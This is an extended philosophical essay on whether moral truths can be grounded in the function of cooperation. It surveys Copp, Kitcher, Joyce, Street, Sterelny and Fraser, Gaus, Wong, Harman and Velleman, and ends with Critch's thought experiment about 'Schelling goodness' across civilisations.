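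On Copp's view, a whole society can be wrong about morality. He imagines one whose members firmly reject birth control, although a code that allowed it would serve their society better. To avoid arguing in a circle, he ignores a society's existing moral values when judging which code would serve it best.

Copp compares wrongness to weight. An object has one weight on Earth and another on Mars, and both are matters of fact. Likewise, an act may be wrong relative to one society and not relative to another. Copp thinks all societies have the same needs, so societies in similar circumstances should usually have similar codes. The evidence would come from studying what societies need and how different rules affect them. On his theory, one code can therefore be more correct than another for a given society, whatever its members believe.

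In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that our ancestors, like chimpanzees, cared enough about each other to live in groups but not enough to do so peacefully. He calls it an altruism failure when someone doesn't respond to another person's wants, for example by keeping all the meat. People learned to make rules that reduced these failures. Kitcher therefore treats ethics as a social technology, and ethical progress as an improvement in how well it works.

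Kitcher's evidence includes the behaviour of other apes and historical changes such as the abolition of slavery. He doesn't think reformers made such changes by detecting moral facts that earlier people had overlooked. He thinks what makes a rule true is that people would adopt it while making progress and then keep it however much further progress they made. This is mainly goal-relative rightness, with the goal taken from the history of ethics, though it also resembles the idea that "righter" answers are those people would converge on. Sterelny and Fraser say that Kitcher treats moral claims as statements without seriously committing himself to moral facts.

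### Could our useful moral beliefs be false?

Richard Joyce and Sharon Street also start from the evolution of morality, but both reject moral truths that don't depend on human attitudes. Each published an influential argument in 2006. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* describes the premises that such arguments share, which are that natural selection explains our moral beliefs, and that it favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. The conclusion is that we have no justification for thinking our beliefs match moral truths that exist independently of our minds.

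Joyce argues that people evolved a moral sense because cooperation benefits them in the long run while cheating is tempting now. Someone who thinks cheating is wrong, and not just unwise, will find it easier to resist. This explanation holds whether or not cheating is wrong. Joyce compares our situation to discovering that someone has secretly given you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. He did lose, but you couldn't trust your belief until you found independent evidence.

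Street presents moral realists with a dilemma about whether evolution pushed our moral beliefs towards stance-independent truths. If it didn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence for many of those beliefs to be true. If it did, realists have to show that this explains our beliefs better than the alternatives do.

*Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law* (Faria and Campos, 2021) attributes to Street the view that moral judgements link situations to responses that helped our ancestors reproduce. She compares this to a Venus flytrap closing on a fly, though she recognises that people also deliberate and give reasons. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children would have left more descendants. On her account, adding that this feeling was correct doesn't help to explain why it spread.

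A reductive naturalist, who identifies moral facts with facts that the sciences can study, can reply that the explanation already includes moral truths. Norms against cheating spread because cheating destroys cooperation, and on Sterelny and Fraser's view, that fact also makes the norms true. They describe several ways people could learn such truths. Children notice and care how their actions make others feel. In a mixed society, people can see whether neighbours who follow other norms support one another or feud. Groups whose norms keep the peace may also do better than other groups.

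Copp gives a similar answer. According to *Darwinism and Moral Realism*, a thesis on the dispute, he thinks evolution led people to follow moral truths approximately, which he calls quasi-tracking. In a passage quoted by forum commenter angra mainyu, Street concludes that Copp's view "is not normative realist in the sense targeted by the Darwinian Dilemma". So her argument can succeed against a more ambitious realism without refuting his.

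But we still need a reason to identify moral facts with facts about cooperation instead of other natural facts. Street argues that naturalists rely on their moral judgements to decide which natural facts are moral facts, and that evolution has influenced those judgements too.

Faria and Campos argue that moral rules that help groups survive and reproduce are likely to reflect objective moral truths. They also describe the Nuer and the Dinka, two genetically similar African peoples who lived in the same environment. Differences in marriage customs helped the Nuer raise larger fighting forces and expand at the Dinka's expense. Most people wouldn't conclude from this that the Nuer's customs were morally better. Judging the same customs by how well they support peaceful cooperation might give a different answer, but evolutionary history doesn't determine which measure to use.

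The arguments from evolution also depend on disputed science. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* asks why temptation would have led people to evolve a special moral sense but not beliefs about storing food for the winter. If it led to both, Joyce's argument could also undermine beliefs about prudence, and perhaps even the standards of evidence it relies on.

Joyce also cites research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that young American children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Later studies found that people draw this line in different places. In 1985, for example, Richard Shweder reported that Indians often treated matters of food, sex and clothing as moral when Americans treated them as conventional. Many of these matters have little obvious connection with cooperation. That is a problem for Joyce's explanation of why the moral sense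 evolved, but it also suggests that much moral thinking doesn't track what helps people cooperate. Sterelny and Fraser can accept this, because they think moral thinking has several origins, but it means they can vindicate less of that thinking.

### Why care about the function?

Our taste for sugar probably evolved because it led our ancestors to eat nourishing food, but this doesn't give you a reason to eat more sugar. Similarly, if morality evolved to support cooperation, someone who learns this could still ask why they should support cooperation.

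G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that goodness could not be identical to any natural property. You can know that a practice supports cooperation and still sensibly ask whether it is good, which seems to show that these are different questions. Reductive naturalists often answer with the example of water. People once knew a great deal about water and could still ask whether it was H2O, even though it always was. So an identity can be true without being obvious to everyone who understands the words.

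This reply removes an objection but doesn't provide evidence that moral facts are facts about cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser also think the comparison with water is misleading in one respect, because facts about cooperation don't make up a moral norm the way hydrogen and oxygen make up water. They prefer a comparison with Daniel Dennett's account of beliefs. On his account, the workings of a person's brain limit which beliefs we can reasonably attribute to them, but each belief need not correspond to a single part of the brain, and more than one description may be equally good. Facts about cooperation could similarly limit which moral codes are acceptable without selecting exactly one.

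Joyce expects a moral fact to do more than describe what makes cooperation work. He expects it to "bind people irrespective of their desires or interests", and he denies that any moral values do. Foot raised a similar doubt when she compared morality to etiquette.

Copp replies that morality has authority because its rules enable people to live together in thriving communities, and that it is a mistake to look for anything more. He treats whether it is rational to be moral as a separate question about how two sets of standards are related. In his view, morality's authority doesn't depend on the answer, just as rationality's authority doesn't depend on whether moral people would always be rational. He admits that this short statement of his position is dogmatic and oversimplified.

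Sterelny and Fraser reply that most people usually benefit from being moral, but don't calculate the benefit each time before feeling guilty or keeping a promise. On their account, evolution and upbringing have given people commitments that they can't easily set aside. So people can be genuinely moral even when it is against their interests, but a person without those commitments could understand the same facts about cooperation and not be motivated by them.

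If owner B lacks these commitments and has found a safe way to cheat A, neither reply gives B a reason to stop. Whether this shows that there are no moral facts depends partly on what we mean by "moral". Sterelny and Fraser allow that people might ordinarily think a moral norm gives everyone an overriding reason to obey it. If they do, there might be no moral facts in the strict sense, only facts that resemble them.

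### When injustice works

A functional theory also has to explain what is wrong with an unjust society that functions well. Millum (2008) argues in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* that many different arrangements let people cooperate for mutual advantage. In one of his examples, A gets 3 and B gets 15 if both cooperate, while A gets 1 and B gets 10 if neither does. A benefits from cooperating even though B gets five times as much.

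Millum says that mutually advantageous arrangements range from the equality of some hunter-gatherers to steep feudal hierarchies. Which one a society adopts depends partly on tradition, sympathy and religion, and partly on who can harm or benefit whom. So successful cooperation doesn't show that people have divided the gains correctly.

Millum also offers a different explanation of a case that some realists use as evidence for moral facts. David Brink argued that injustice explains the unrest in South Africa under apartheid, because different but similarly oppressive laws would also have led to unrest. Millum replies that people resist when social institutions don't serve their interests, which explains the unrest without assuming that there are moral facts. His explanation also implies that unequal institutions can be stable when everyone does better under them than they would without cooperation.

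A defender of moral facts could reply that such facts are vague, or that different societies express the same values in different ways, for example by honouring the dead with different funerals. Millum thinks that societies' arrangements vary too much for either reply to succeed. They range from gross inequality to wide-ranging equality, and from retribution to forgiveness. Most moral disputes are about where between these extremes the right answer lies, so a theory that permits all of these arrangements would resolve very few of them.

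For Sterelny and Fraser, moral truths come from near-optimal norms with "appropriately distributed" gains, so it isn't enough that an arrangement benefits everyone. But it isn't clear what makes a distribution appropriate, for example when a society of 90 workers and 10 rulers could adopt either a caste system or equal shares.

| Arrangement | Each worker gets | Each ruler gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
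| No cooperation | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Caste system | 2 | 50 | 680 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | 600 |

Everyone does better under either system than with no cooperation, and the caste system produces more in total. A worker who leaves it gets 1 instead of 2, so each worker has a reason to stay. If an appropriate distribution is just one that keeps people cooperating, the caste system could qualify. If it has to be fairer than that, the theory must explain why fairness matters beyond its contribution to stability.

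Defenders can point out that real systems of oppression often waste talent and require guards, and sometimes provoke revolts. If these losses reduced each ruler's payoff to 30, the caste system would produce only 480 in total, and equal shares would be better by both standards. Sterelny and Fraser also expect some of a society's accepted norms to be tools of exploitation that survive because of inequalities in power and wealth. Defenders can therefore use a functional theory to condemn many real cases. But that judgment could change if the rulers found a way to prevent revolts with fewer resources, and people who call caste wrong don't usually mean that enforcing it takes too many resources.

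Slavery is easier to condemn if we compare it with masters leaving enslaved people alone, since enslaved people would often be better off that way. In practice, though, someone who refuses to work may be beaten or killed, and obeying is an advantage compared with that. To rule out this second comparison, the theory needs something like Gauthier's proviso, which excludes benefits gained by making others worse off.

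Another of Copp's replies is that a society must enable its members to meet their needs in order to meet its own. He ignores the society's existing moral values, so a widespread belief that some people are born to serve wouldn't help to justify slavery. But he still has to specify who counts as a member. Slaveholders could agree that a society should meet its members' needs while denying that slaves are members. He would find it even harder to condemn a caste system that met everyone's basic needs.

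Kitcher's theory gives a more direct reason to condemn slavery. Masters who disregard what enslaved people want are failing to be altruistic, however productive the plantation is, so abolition can count as progress even if it reduces output. But if the original purpose of ethics was to prevent conflict within small groups, a master might claim to have prevented conflict by force. To answer him, we have to say that altruism should include the people he has subdued. That seems right, but it is a judgement about whose wants matter, not just a finding about why ethics began.

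### Those who have nothing to bargain with

Suppose that C, who lives beside the field, has a severe intellectual disability and loves watching the birds on the wetland. A path would be worth 10 to C, but A and B would each lose 1, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. C can't pay for the path, help with the field or make trouble for A and B, so they have nothing to gain from bargaining with C.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argues that morality consists of restrictions that rational people accept because each benefits when the others accept them too. He accepted that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth therefore fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. A and B might still build the path because they are fond of C, but their agreement wouldn't require it. Sterelny and Fraser say that their view resembles Gauthier's in treating moral thinking as a development of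 prudence, so they face a similar problem.

Mutual advantage can protect some vulnerable people. A and B might support care for disabled people because either could become disabled in an accident or have a disabled child. But they know they can't become nonhuman animals or people born with C's disability. If A has no children and doesn't expect any, this kind of insurance gives A little reason to help C.

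Martha Nussbaum objected to this way of thinking about justice in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Her main target was Rawls, whose imagined agreement is between people with roughly equal abilities who cooperate for mutual advantage. She argued that such theories conflate who designs the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. C can't help write the rules, but the rules may still have to protect C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* similarly distinguishes those who can recognise moral claims from those who can be wronged.

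Nussbaum also pointed out that many people with disabilities can do productive work when society makes suitable arrangements, and that everyone depends on others for part of their life. But she argued that each person is entitled to the opportunities needed for a life with dignity, including health, play and relationships, whether or not they are useful to others. She thought animals are also entitled to opportunities to flourish in their own ways. On her view, C has a claim to a decent life even if nobody else gains from it.

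This introduces a value other than mutual advantage, and Gauthier could ask Nussbaum why A and B must accept it. But few people would give it up entirely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, people generally believe, at least in principle, that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status. Philosophers have had great difficulty justifying this without giving the same status to most animals. So other philosophers also have trouble explaining what we owe to whom, though Gauthier's theory rejects a belief that most of them try to preserve.

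Copp thinks a society-centred theory can avoid Gauthier's conclusion. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* (1997), he argues that members of other societies, animals and even parts of the environment might have a moral status that doesn't derive from anyone else's. In *Animals, Fundamental Moral Standing, and Speciesism* (2012), he argues that we have direct duties to animals.

One way to defend this is to separate the purpose of a moral code from the content of its rules. A society might need a code so that its members can live together, but the best code could still require them to protect C for C's own sake. Teaching children to care about anyone who suffers may work better than teaching them to check first whether that person can return the help. Sterelny and Fraser's account of how people choose partners could support this, since someone who is kind only when it benefits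 them may be a bad partner.

This is the best answer available to a functional theory that doesn't add another value, but it depends on how human sympathy works. If people could learn to treat each other well while remaining indifferent to C, the argument would no longer give them a reason to treat C well. Many societies have combined strong loyalty among their members with cruelty to animals or outsiders. The answer also seems to give the wrong explanation. If A torments C, this is surely wrong mainly because of what it does to C, not because A may become less reliable in dealing with B.

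Raemon separates coordination from doing good in *Morality as “Coordination”, vs “Do-Gooding”* (2020). We might rank lying, stealing, killing and torture by how bad they are, but we can also ask whether the victim belongs to our own group, to a group we could trade with, or to neither. People have an incentive not to harm members of their own group or potential trading partners, because cooperating with them is valuable. Powerless people can't offer that incentive. Raemon says that keeping slaves may even be "locally beneficial", but that a powerful society might still give up slavery out of empathy or a belief in human dignity.

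Raemon thinks that groups mostly have to deal with these concerns in order, because people who constantly betray each other have little to spare for anyone else. This is plausible as a broad pattern, though the post offers no historical evidence. One reader wondered how much of the campaign against slavery was an attempt by some rich and powerful people to weaken others. If much of it was, abolition is weaker evidence that societies become more concerned about the powerless once they have more to spare.

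Both doubts are about why people change their behaviour, and neither affects the distinction between cooperating and doing good. A successful group may have more resources for helping the powerless, but its success alone doesn't show that it should help them. Sterelny and Fraser could accept that concern for the powerless comes from another part of morality, since they never claimed that all moral thinking tracks what makes cooperation work. Facts about cooperation would then be at most some of the moral facts. A and B could know every fact about cooperation and still disagree about whether they owe C a path.

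## Is there one adequate morality or several?

If morality has a function, as some accounts of moral truth claim, several moralities might perform it well enough, just as farmers can keep a canal working whether they share its water by contribution or by need. This would be a kind of moral relativism, because there would be no single true morality. But some moralities would still be mistaken, because they would not perform the function at all.

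### What Wong's limits exclude

David Wong defends a view of this kind, which he calls pluralistic relativism, in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that more than one morality is true, but that human nature and circumstances limit what a true morality can be. According to Christopher Gowans's 2007 review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Wong thinks morality exists to sustain social cooperation and to help individuals flourish. Wong combines these functions with facts about people, such as their need for company and the strength of their self-interest, to work out what any adequate morality must include. The table adds an example of a morality that each requirement would exclude.

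| An adequate morality must | Wong's reason | A morality that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to return good for good | Cooperation can't depend on pure altruism | One class must serve another, which owes it nothing |
| Support close relationships, as in families | Children need carers to become adults who can set priorities and act on them | Parents must treat their own children exactly like strangers |
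| Offer reasons that can move people in general | Otherwise it could not do its job | Everyone must stop caring about food, friends and comfort |
| Value peaceful coexistence with people who hold rival moral views | Serious disagreement persists among people who have to live together | Believers must convert or expel everyone who disagrees |

Gowans doubts that the facts about human nature are as settled as Wong needs them to be. Mahayana Buddhists hold that everyone can, with great difficulty, overcome self-interest completely and seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings. If they are right, an adequate morality could require more altruism than Wong allows. But it would also have to work for the many people who never fully overcome self-interest.

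Many moralities pass all four tests. Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad just as her parents are becoming frail. In one society, people would say she ought to stay, because her parents cared for her and family duties come before a career. In another, they would say she may go, as long as she visits and helps to pay for her parents' care, because her life is her own. Each morality asks her to repay her parents, values families, appeals to motives that people have, and can tolerate the other society. Machuca, in another review of *Natural Moralities*, says that Wong sees this pattern in Chinese and Western traditions, which both value community and individual rights but prioritize them differently.

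On Wong's view, a group's norms determine which moral statements are true for its members, as long as the norms stay within the universal limits. "She ought to stay" could therefore be true in the first society and false in the second.

Wong argues that pluralistic relativism explains an experience he calls moral ambivalence. You disagree with someone about a moral question, see that their answer is reasonable too, and become less sure that yours is the only right one. Gowans replies that few people feel this way, and that those who do may already be relativists. But Gowans thinks Wong's main argument doesn't depend on ambivalence. If the facts about human nature exclude some moralities and leave several others, pluralistic relativism is already plausible.

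A harder problem is what counts as a group. Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in the United States, where most people are more individualistic. If the majority's norms determine what is morally true, the families are wrong only because they are outnumbered. Wong would say that they also belong to the Confucian tradition, which supports them. But the two groups' norms conflict, and Wong doesn't explain which norms count. If the answer depended on each person's mix of groups, moral truth could vary from person to person, which Wong wants to avoid.

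### Are the limits already liberal?

The requirement to coexist with people who disagree sounds like a liberal value, and Machuca wonders whether it is only a value of Wong's own group. If it is, a morality could reject it and still be adequate, as long as it met the other requirements.

Wong argues that every society needs to value accommodating people who disagree, because serious moral disagreements continue among people who need to live together. Accommodation keeps each society stable and lets different societies live in peace. This argument is convincing for a large country with several religions, none of which can suppress the others. It is less convincing for an isolated village where nearly everyone agrees, or for a government that can easily silence the few who disagree.

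Individual flourishing may also seem like a liberal goal. In the summary of *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong describes morality's role for the individual as promoting "internal motivational coherence", which roughly means that a person's motives fit together. A society that cares little about individual freedom could accept this goal more easily than flourishing. But the goal also rules out fewer moralities, since someone raised to want only to serve a master may have perfectly coherent motives.

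In other ways, Wong is hard to accuse of liberal bias. He sides with Confucians and communitarians in criticising Rawls for neglecting community and family. He argues that liberal societies need strong communities because people develop, through close relationships, the abilities they need to run their own lives. His theory therefore makes demands on liberal moralities too.

### A bargain between the strong and the weak

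Gilbert Harman's relativism has fewer built-in limits. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argued that morality comes from a tacit agreement. Each person intends to behave in certain ways on the understanding that others intend the same, and people with unequal power and wealth adjust these intentions through implicit bargaining.

Harman thought this explained why most people consider the duty not to harm stronger than the duty to help. For example, they think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Everyone is vulnerable to violence, so everyone benefits from an agreement not to harm each other. A strong duty to help would mainly benefit the poor and weak, while the rich and strong would do most of the helping. The two sides therefore compromise on a strict rule against harm and a weaker duty to help.

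If Harman is right, the balance should change with people's circumstances. For example, the rich would have reason to accept a stronger duty to help if an epidemic made them as likely as the poor to need it. But the difference could have other explanations. Even people with equal power might make the duty to help less strict than the duty not to harm, because a person can avoid harming anyone but can't help everyone at once.

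Harman's explanation may also undermine the belief it explains. Someone who learns that the duty to help is weak only because the rich refused to accept a stronger one may stop thinking that it should be weak. Harman can answer that nothing beyond the agreement could make the duty stronger. But a poor person could accept that the agreement exists and still call it unfair.

Lomasky points out in *Harman's Moral Relativism* that Harman applies his theory only to the moral judgements he calls inner judgements. These are judgements that someone ought to have acted differently, and anyone who makes one assumes that the person had a reason to do so. If raiders have no agreement with a village, the villagers can call them dangerous enemies, but on Harman's theory they can't truly say that the raiders ought morally to have left them alone. Many people would find that hard to accept. On Wong's theory,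 the villagers can also condemn the raiders' morality for failing to meet the universal requirements.

### Communities with similar moralities

In a 2013 book, J. David Velleman gives a different reason to expect moralities to vary without becoming completely unlike each other. He thinks "wrong" works like "tall". A man can be tall for one people and not for another, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without a comparison. Likewise, he thinks an act can only be wrong for the members of some community.

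Velleman's explanation begins with people's need to deal with each other, which requires them to understand what others are doing and make themselves understood. This is much easier if most people in a community feel and act in familiar ways. People therefore come to share customs, and Velleman thinks those customs get their authority from people's need to understand each other. Human nature limits which customs they can share, since people everywhere dislike pain and want company.

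Velleman also thinks coordination favours customs that benefit everyone. If two people are rowing a boat with one oar each, neither can leave the work to the other, because the boat would then go round in circles. They need to find a level of effort that suits them both. He therefore expects communities to develop recognisably moral ways of life, though some may be appalling versions of morality. He doesn't expect them all to reach the same way of life, because the changes a community has reason to make depend on the customs it already has.

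Velleman admits that tasks such as riding a tandem bicycle are different, because each rider can ease off and let the other do the work. The owners deciding whether to clear each other's ditches are in a similar position. Even when nobody can gain by shirking, people can coordinate on something bad, as Myerson's aggressive islanders do. Agents with coloured tags can settle on a custom that discriminates against one colour. The need to coordinate may favour some cooperation but doesn't reliably favour good or fair customs.

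Kauppinen (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, objects that being ordinary isn't enough to justify something. If police ordinarily arrest black people brutally, he says, the problem is that this is ordinary. He also thinks people often offer reasons that they expect to convince any reasonable person, not just their neighbours. It sounds odd to say that torture is wrong but that it isn't wrong for the Islamic State to torture, and it wouldn't sound odd if "wrong" meant "wrong for us".

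Velleman allows that some ways of life help people understand each other better than others, so a community can make progress by that standard. But he thinks the existence of a better way of life elsewhere doesn't give the community's members reasons to change. Kauppinen agrees that Western customs give the Kikuyu of Kenya no reason to stop cutting girls' genitals, and for Kauppinen any reason they do have is that the girls suffer.

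### Rules that everyone prefers to no rule

Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), asked which moral rules people could accept as having authority over them when they disagree about what matters in life. He summarised his answer in *Précis* (2013). He imagines slightly idealised versions of a society's members, who reason well and judge proposed rules by their own values. They will rank the rules differently, but they may all prefer some of these rules to having no rule. From the rules they all prefer to having none, Gaus removes any that everyone ranks below the same alternative. He calls the rest the optimal eligible set.

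In the field example, suppose the owners care only about their payoffs and each gets 0 without a rule. The table shows some plans they could consider.

| Plan | A gets | B gets | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland every year | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Orchard 1/4 of the time, otherwise wetland | 6 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Orchard 2/5 of the time, otherwise wetland | 7.2 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Orchard 99 years in 100, otherwise wetland | 11.92 | 0.06 | Yes |
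| Orchard every year | 12 | 0 | No, because B does no better than with no rule |
| Orchard and fenced reserve in alternate years | 6 | 3 | No, because another plan is better for both |

The last plan fails because both owners would prefer three orchard years and seven wetland years in every ten, which would give A 6.4 and B 4.2. Every split between orchard and wetland passes except a permanent orchard. The answers given by Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and the egalitarian rule therefore all pass the test, and only the utilitarian answer fails.

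Gaus doesn't think the owners need a philosophical argument to choose among the remaining splits. He compares the choice to a game like that of the two diners. As more people follow a rule, following it becomes more worthwhile for everyone else, so a society can settle on one rule even if many members would have preferred another. Before a society settles on a rule, he says, no rule in the set is better than any other from an impartial point of view. Once it does, only that rule has moral authority, because people can rely on each other to follow it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Order of Public Reason* explains that each issue has its own set of acceptable rules.

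The set of splits depends largely on what would happen without a rule. If A could then seize the field, the set would shrink to the splits that favour A, but only because A is stronger.

The caste system in the earlier example would also pass if people cared only about their payoffs, since everyone does better than with no rule and the rulers would lose from equal shares. Gaus can exclude it in two ways. Workers judge rules by their values as well as their payoffs, so they might prefer having no rule to accepting that they are inferior. He also thinks people who see themselves as agents with their own goals must all accept basic rights to freedom and to protection from harm. These rights take priority, so a rule that violates them isn't acceptable even if everyone gains from it. But then comparing a rule with having no rule isn't enough to exclude injustice.

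Lister (2011) argues that reasonable people will also disagree about which laws are in the eligible set. Some philosophers want the test to forbid governments from promoting a particular idea of the good life but let them redistribute wealth. To get both results, they need quite specific assumptions about which moral preferences are reasonable and how to measure coercion. The test is meant to deal with disagreement, but its results can depend on judgements that people dispute.

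### One principle with many results

Moral realists can accept that what people ought to do varies from place to place. Drivers ought to keep left in Britain and right in France, but both rules follow from the principle that drivers should avoid endangering others. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan gives the example of diet. Someone who lacks calcium may need dairy products that would make another person ill, yet there are objective facts about what each should eat. Kauppinen notes that whether it is wrong to dance at a funeral can depend on whether dancing is disrespectful there. A believer in a single true morality can accept this, because the principle of showing respect stays the same.

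This can explain a lot of moral variety, including some of what Gaus describes. If several rules for sharing a field are acceptable, a single principle may require people to follow whichever rule they have established.

Wong answers that a universal principle isn't enough for a society to settle its moral questions. The society also has to decide which values take priority, and human nature doesn't determine which ones should. People have to make these choices mainly as a group, since cooperation would break down if everyone made their own.

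A realist could turn this answer into another principle, that people should follow their group's norms as long as those norms meet the universal requirements. Wong and the realist might then agree about what almost everyone ought to do, and disagree only about why. But this principle doesn't help someone who belongs to two groups. Drivers rarely have this problem, because each road is in one country, but a woman who has Confucian parents and lives in an individualistic society does.

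Hardly any British driver thinks that keeping left is morally better than keeping right, but people who put individual rights before family duty usually think their ranking is better, or at least that they have reasons for it beyond their neighbours' agreement. The traffic comparison therefore works well for ways of showing respect or marking property, but is less convincing for the disagreements that interest Wong most.

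There could also be several kinds of rightness. The online post *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* compares moral disputes to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. The answer depends on whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or a hearer's experience. The post suggests that "right" also has several meanings, and that many moral questions have definite answers once we choose one. According to the post, this doesn't help someone who isn't sure which meaning they have in mind.

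In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane makes a related argument using geometry. The question of whether certain lines must meet has one answer if it is about physical space. If it is about pure mathematics, it has different answers in different geometries, and no geometry is the only true one. If moralities are like geometries, there could be real facts about what is right according to each, but those facts would not settle which morality to live by. Clarke-Doane concludes that realism and objectivity, which people often treat as the same thing, are in tension.

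### The interrupted game

Some critics of moral objectivity start from a case that seems to have no right answer. Two players each put $50 into a pot, which goes to the first to win six coin tosses. Something interrupts the game after eight tosses, when one player has won five and the other three. The players never discussed what to do if this happened, and there are at least four ways to divide the money.

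| Leader gets | Other player gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | The leader was ahead |
| $50 | $50 | Nobody won the game |
| $62.50 | $37.50 | The leader had won five of the eight tosses |
| $87.50 | $12.50 | The leader had a 7/8 chance of winning |

The last division reflects the other player's 1/8 chance of winning, since they would have needed to win three tosses in a row. The critics argue that if morality were objective, one of these divisions would be the fair one. Since none seems to be, they conclude that there are no objective moral truths about such questions.

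A realist could apply the traffic reply and say that the players should do what both could reasonably have expected. In a club that always returns the stakes, each should get $50. In one that always divides the pot by the chances of winning, the leader should get $87.50. This works when there is a custom, but in the puzzle there isn't one. The realist can then say that more than one division is permissible, and that this is an objective truth. The players would be free to bargain or toss a coin.

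The realist can also reply that some moral questions could lack a single answer even if others have one, just as some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Even in this game, it would clearly be unfair for the player who was behind to take the whole pot. Nor does not knowing how to divide $100 give us a reason to doubt that torture is wrong.

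Thinking about the puzzle also narrows the options. Suppose the interruption had come after a single toss. Dividing the pot by tosses won, or giving it all to whoever was ahead, would award the full $100 to the player who won that toss, even though that player's chance of winning the game was only about 62 percent. That leaves returning the stakes, which treats the bet as cancelled, and dividing the pot by each player's chance of winning, which treats each player as owning a position with a certain value. Some questions that seem to have no answer may just need more thought.

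Both replies are easier to accept when little is at stake. Players who can't decide between two fair divisions can toss a coin, but few people would tell the woman with frail parents to do the same. If a realist thinks one society is right about what she should do, pointing out that other questions have definite answers doesn't show which society it is. A realist who thinks both moralities are permissible concedes much of what Wong says about how people may live.

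## Would very different minds settle on the same answers?

Wong's limits on an adequate morality come from facts about human beings. If beings had other needs, their moralities might have different limits. If they still settled on some of the same answers, neither human nature nor people copying one another could explain the agreement. Nobody has met such beings, so the evidence consists of experiments with artificial agents and arguments about what such beings would have to be like.

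### One question for every civilisation

The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes a thought experiment in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). Beings from every kind of successful civilisation in the universe must answer a question such as "is stealing good or bad?" They have no shared history and can't communicate, and each tries to give the answer that will be most common. The rules are common knowledge. Critch calls the most common answer the cosmic Schelling answer, after Schelling's work on focal points, and calls stealing "Schelling-bad" if that answer is "bad".

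Critch insists that this is a claim about what beings would say in a hypothetical game, not about what is bad. When these beings call stealing bad, they mean only that it counts against a plan, and a plan that involves stealing could still be worth carrying out.

To show why trying to agree helps, Critch asks you to imagine that you are meeting someone in Paris tomorrow but neither of you has named a place or time. He expects you to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. You would be more confident if you both knew the phone network was down, because each would know the other was guessing too. You would probably be more confident still if ten randomly chosen strangers joined in and everyone tried to go where the largest group would be, because the most common choice in a group is easier to predict than one person's choice.

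Suppose each person independently picks the tower with probability 0.6. A majority of 11 people will then pick it about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98 percent of the time. Crossing Paris takes effort, so more people will make the trip if they are more confident that others will be there, and this raises everyone's confidence further. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect.

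All the civilisations in the universe would make a very large group, but a larger group only reduces the effect of chance. If you are wrong about what people in Paris tend to choose, adding more people will make you more confident but won't correct the mistake. One of Critch's readers, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame.

### Why stealing would come out as bad

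Critch wants a definition of stealing that makes sense for any civilisation. Roughly, it is taking resources without permission from an agent that can coordinate with others, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument then has five steps:

1. Any being or group that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay under its control. Stealing disrupts those plans, so most civilisations, counted by population, would probably develop some norm against it.
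2. It is hard to imagine a civilisation that openly considers stealing good. Its members would have to spend heavily on guarding what they had, and long-term plans would be difficult. The exceptions seem to require a civilisation without separate parts, or a different meaning of "stealing".
3. This difference between the two norms is easy to notice, because the case against stealing is short and uses only very general ideas.
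4. Beings who are trying to give the most common answer will expect others to notice the difference, and to expect the same of everyone else.
5. "Bad" is therefore the answer they would converge on.

He similarly argues that trade is good when it helps both parties survive or grow, and thinks that lying and killing would be judged bad. These norms can apply between people, countries or civilisations. Norms that help at every scale should support larger civilisations, whose members then make up a larger share of the population that answers.

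Critch is less sure about questions that depend on human biology. He guesses that punishing a man for a loving relationship with another man would be Schelling-bad. But many civilisations may have nothing like men or sex, so showing this would take a longer argument.

Relying on simple arguments can also mislead us. Suppose 10 percent of beings would call something good for a simple reason, 20 percent would call it bad for a different simple reason, and 70 percent would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. From the simple reasons alone, we might guess that most beings would call it bad, although 80 percent would call it good.

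This argument relies heavily on its definition of stealing, since nearly everyone will disapprove of an act that violates someone's permission and destabilises their plans. Critch accepts that the first steps are almost obvious and says they need to be, because only an easy argument can give everyone the same starting point. For him, the interesting part is how a small difference grows when everyone is trying to agree.

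But the definition leaves out some of the hardest cases. Critch excludes predators and parasites from it when everyone can reliably expect what they will take. By the same reasoning, a lord who takes half of every farmer's harvest each year may not be stealing, since the farmers expect it. The rule could even protect the lord's share from a farmer who tried to keep it. Under the rule, neither owner A nor owner B should seize land the other controls, but the rule doesn't determine who should control the land in the first place.

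### Knowing the answer without living by it

Beings can recognise a cosmic Schelling answer without approving of it or acting on it. Critch recalls that in communities where he grew up, everyone would have known to answer "bad" if a survey had asked about premarital sex and told them to match each other's answers. Most of them were having premarital sex anyway. Likewise, a civilisation of thieves could work out that "stealing is bad" is the cosmic answer and keep stealing.

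The obvious answer can also be terrible. Another reader imagined asking people on the street in a dictatorship what should happen to an opponent of the regime. "Execute him" might be the safe answer and the one everybody expects, even if most people privately disagree. This is a stronger objection to Schelling answers within one society than to cosmic ones, because distant civilisations would find it harder to frighten each other into agreement. But it shows that an answer's merit has to come from the reasons that make it obvious.

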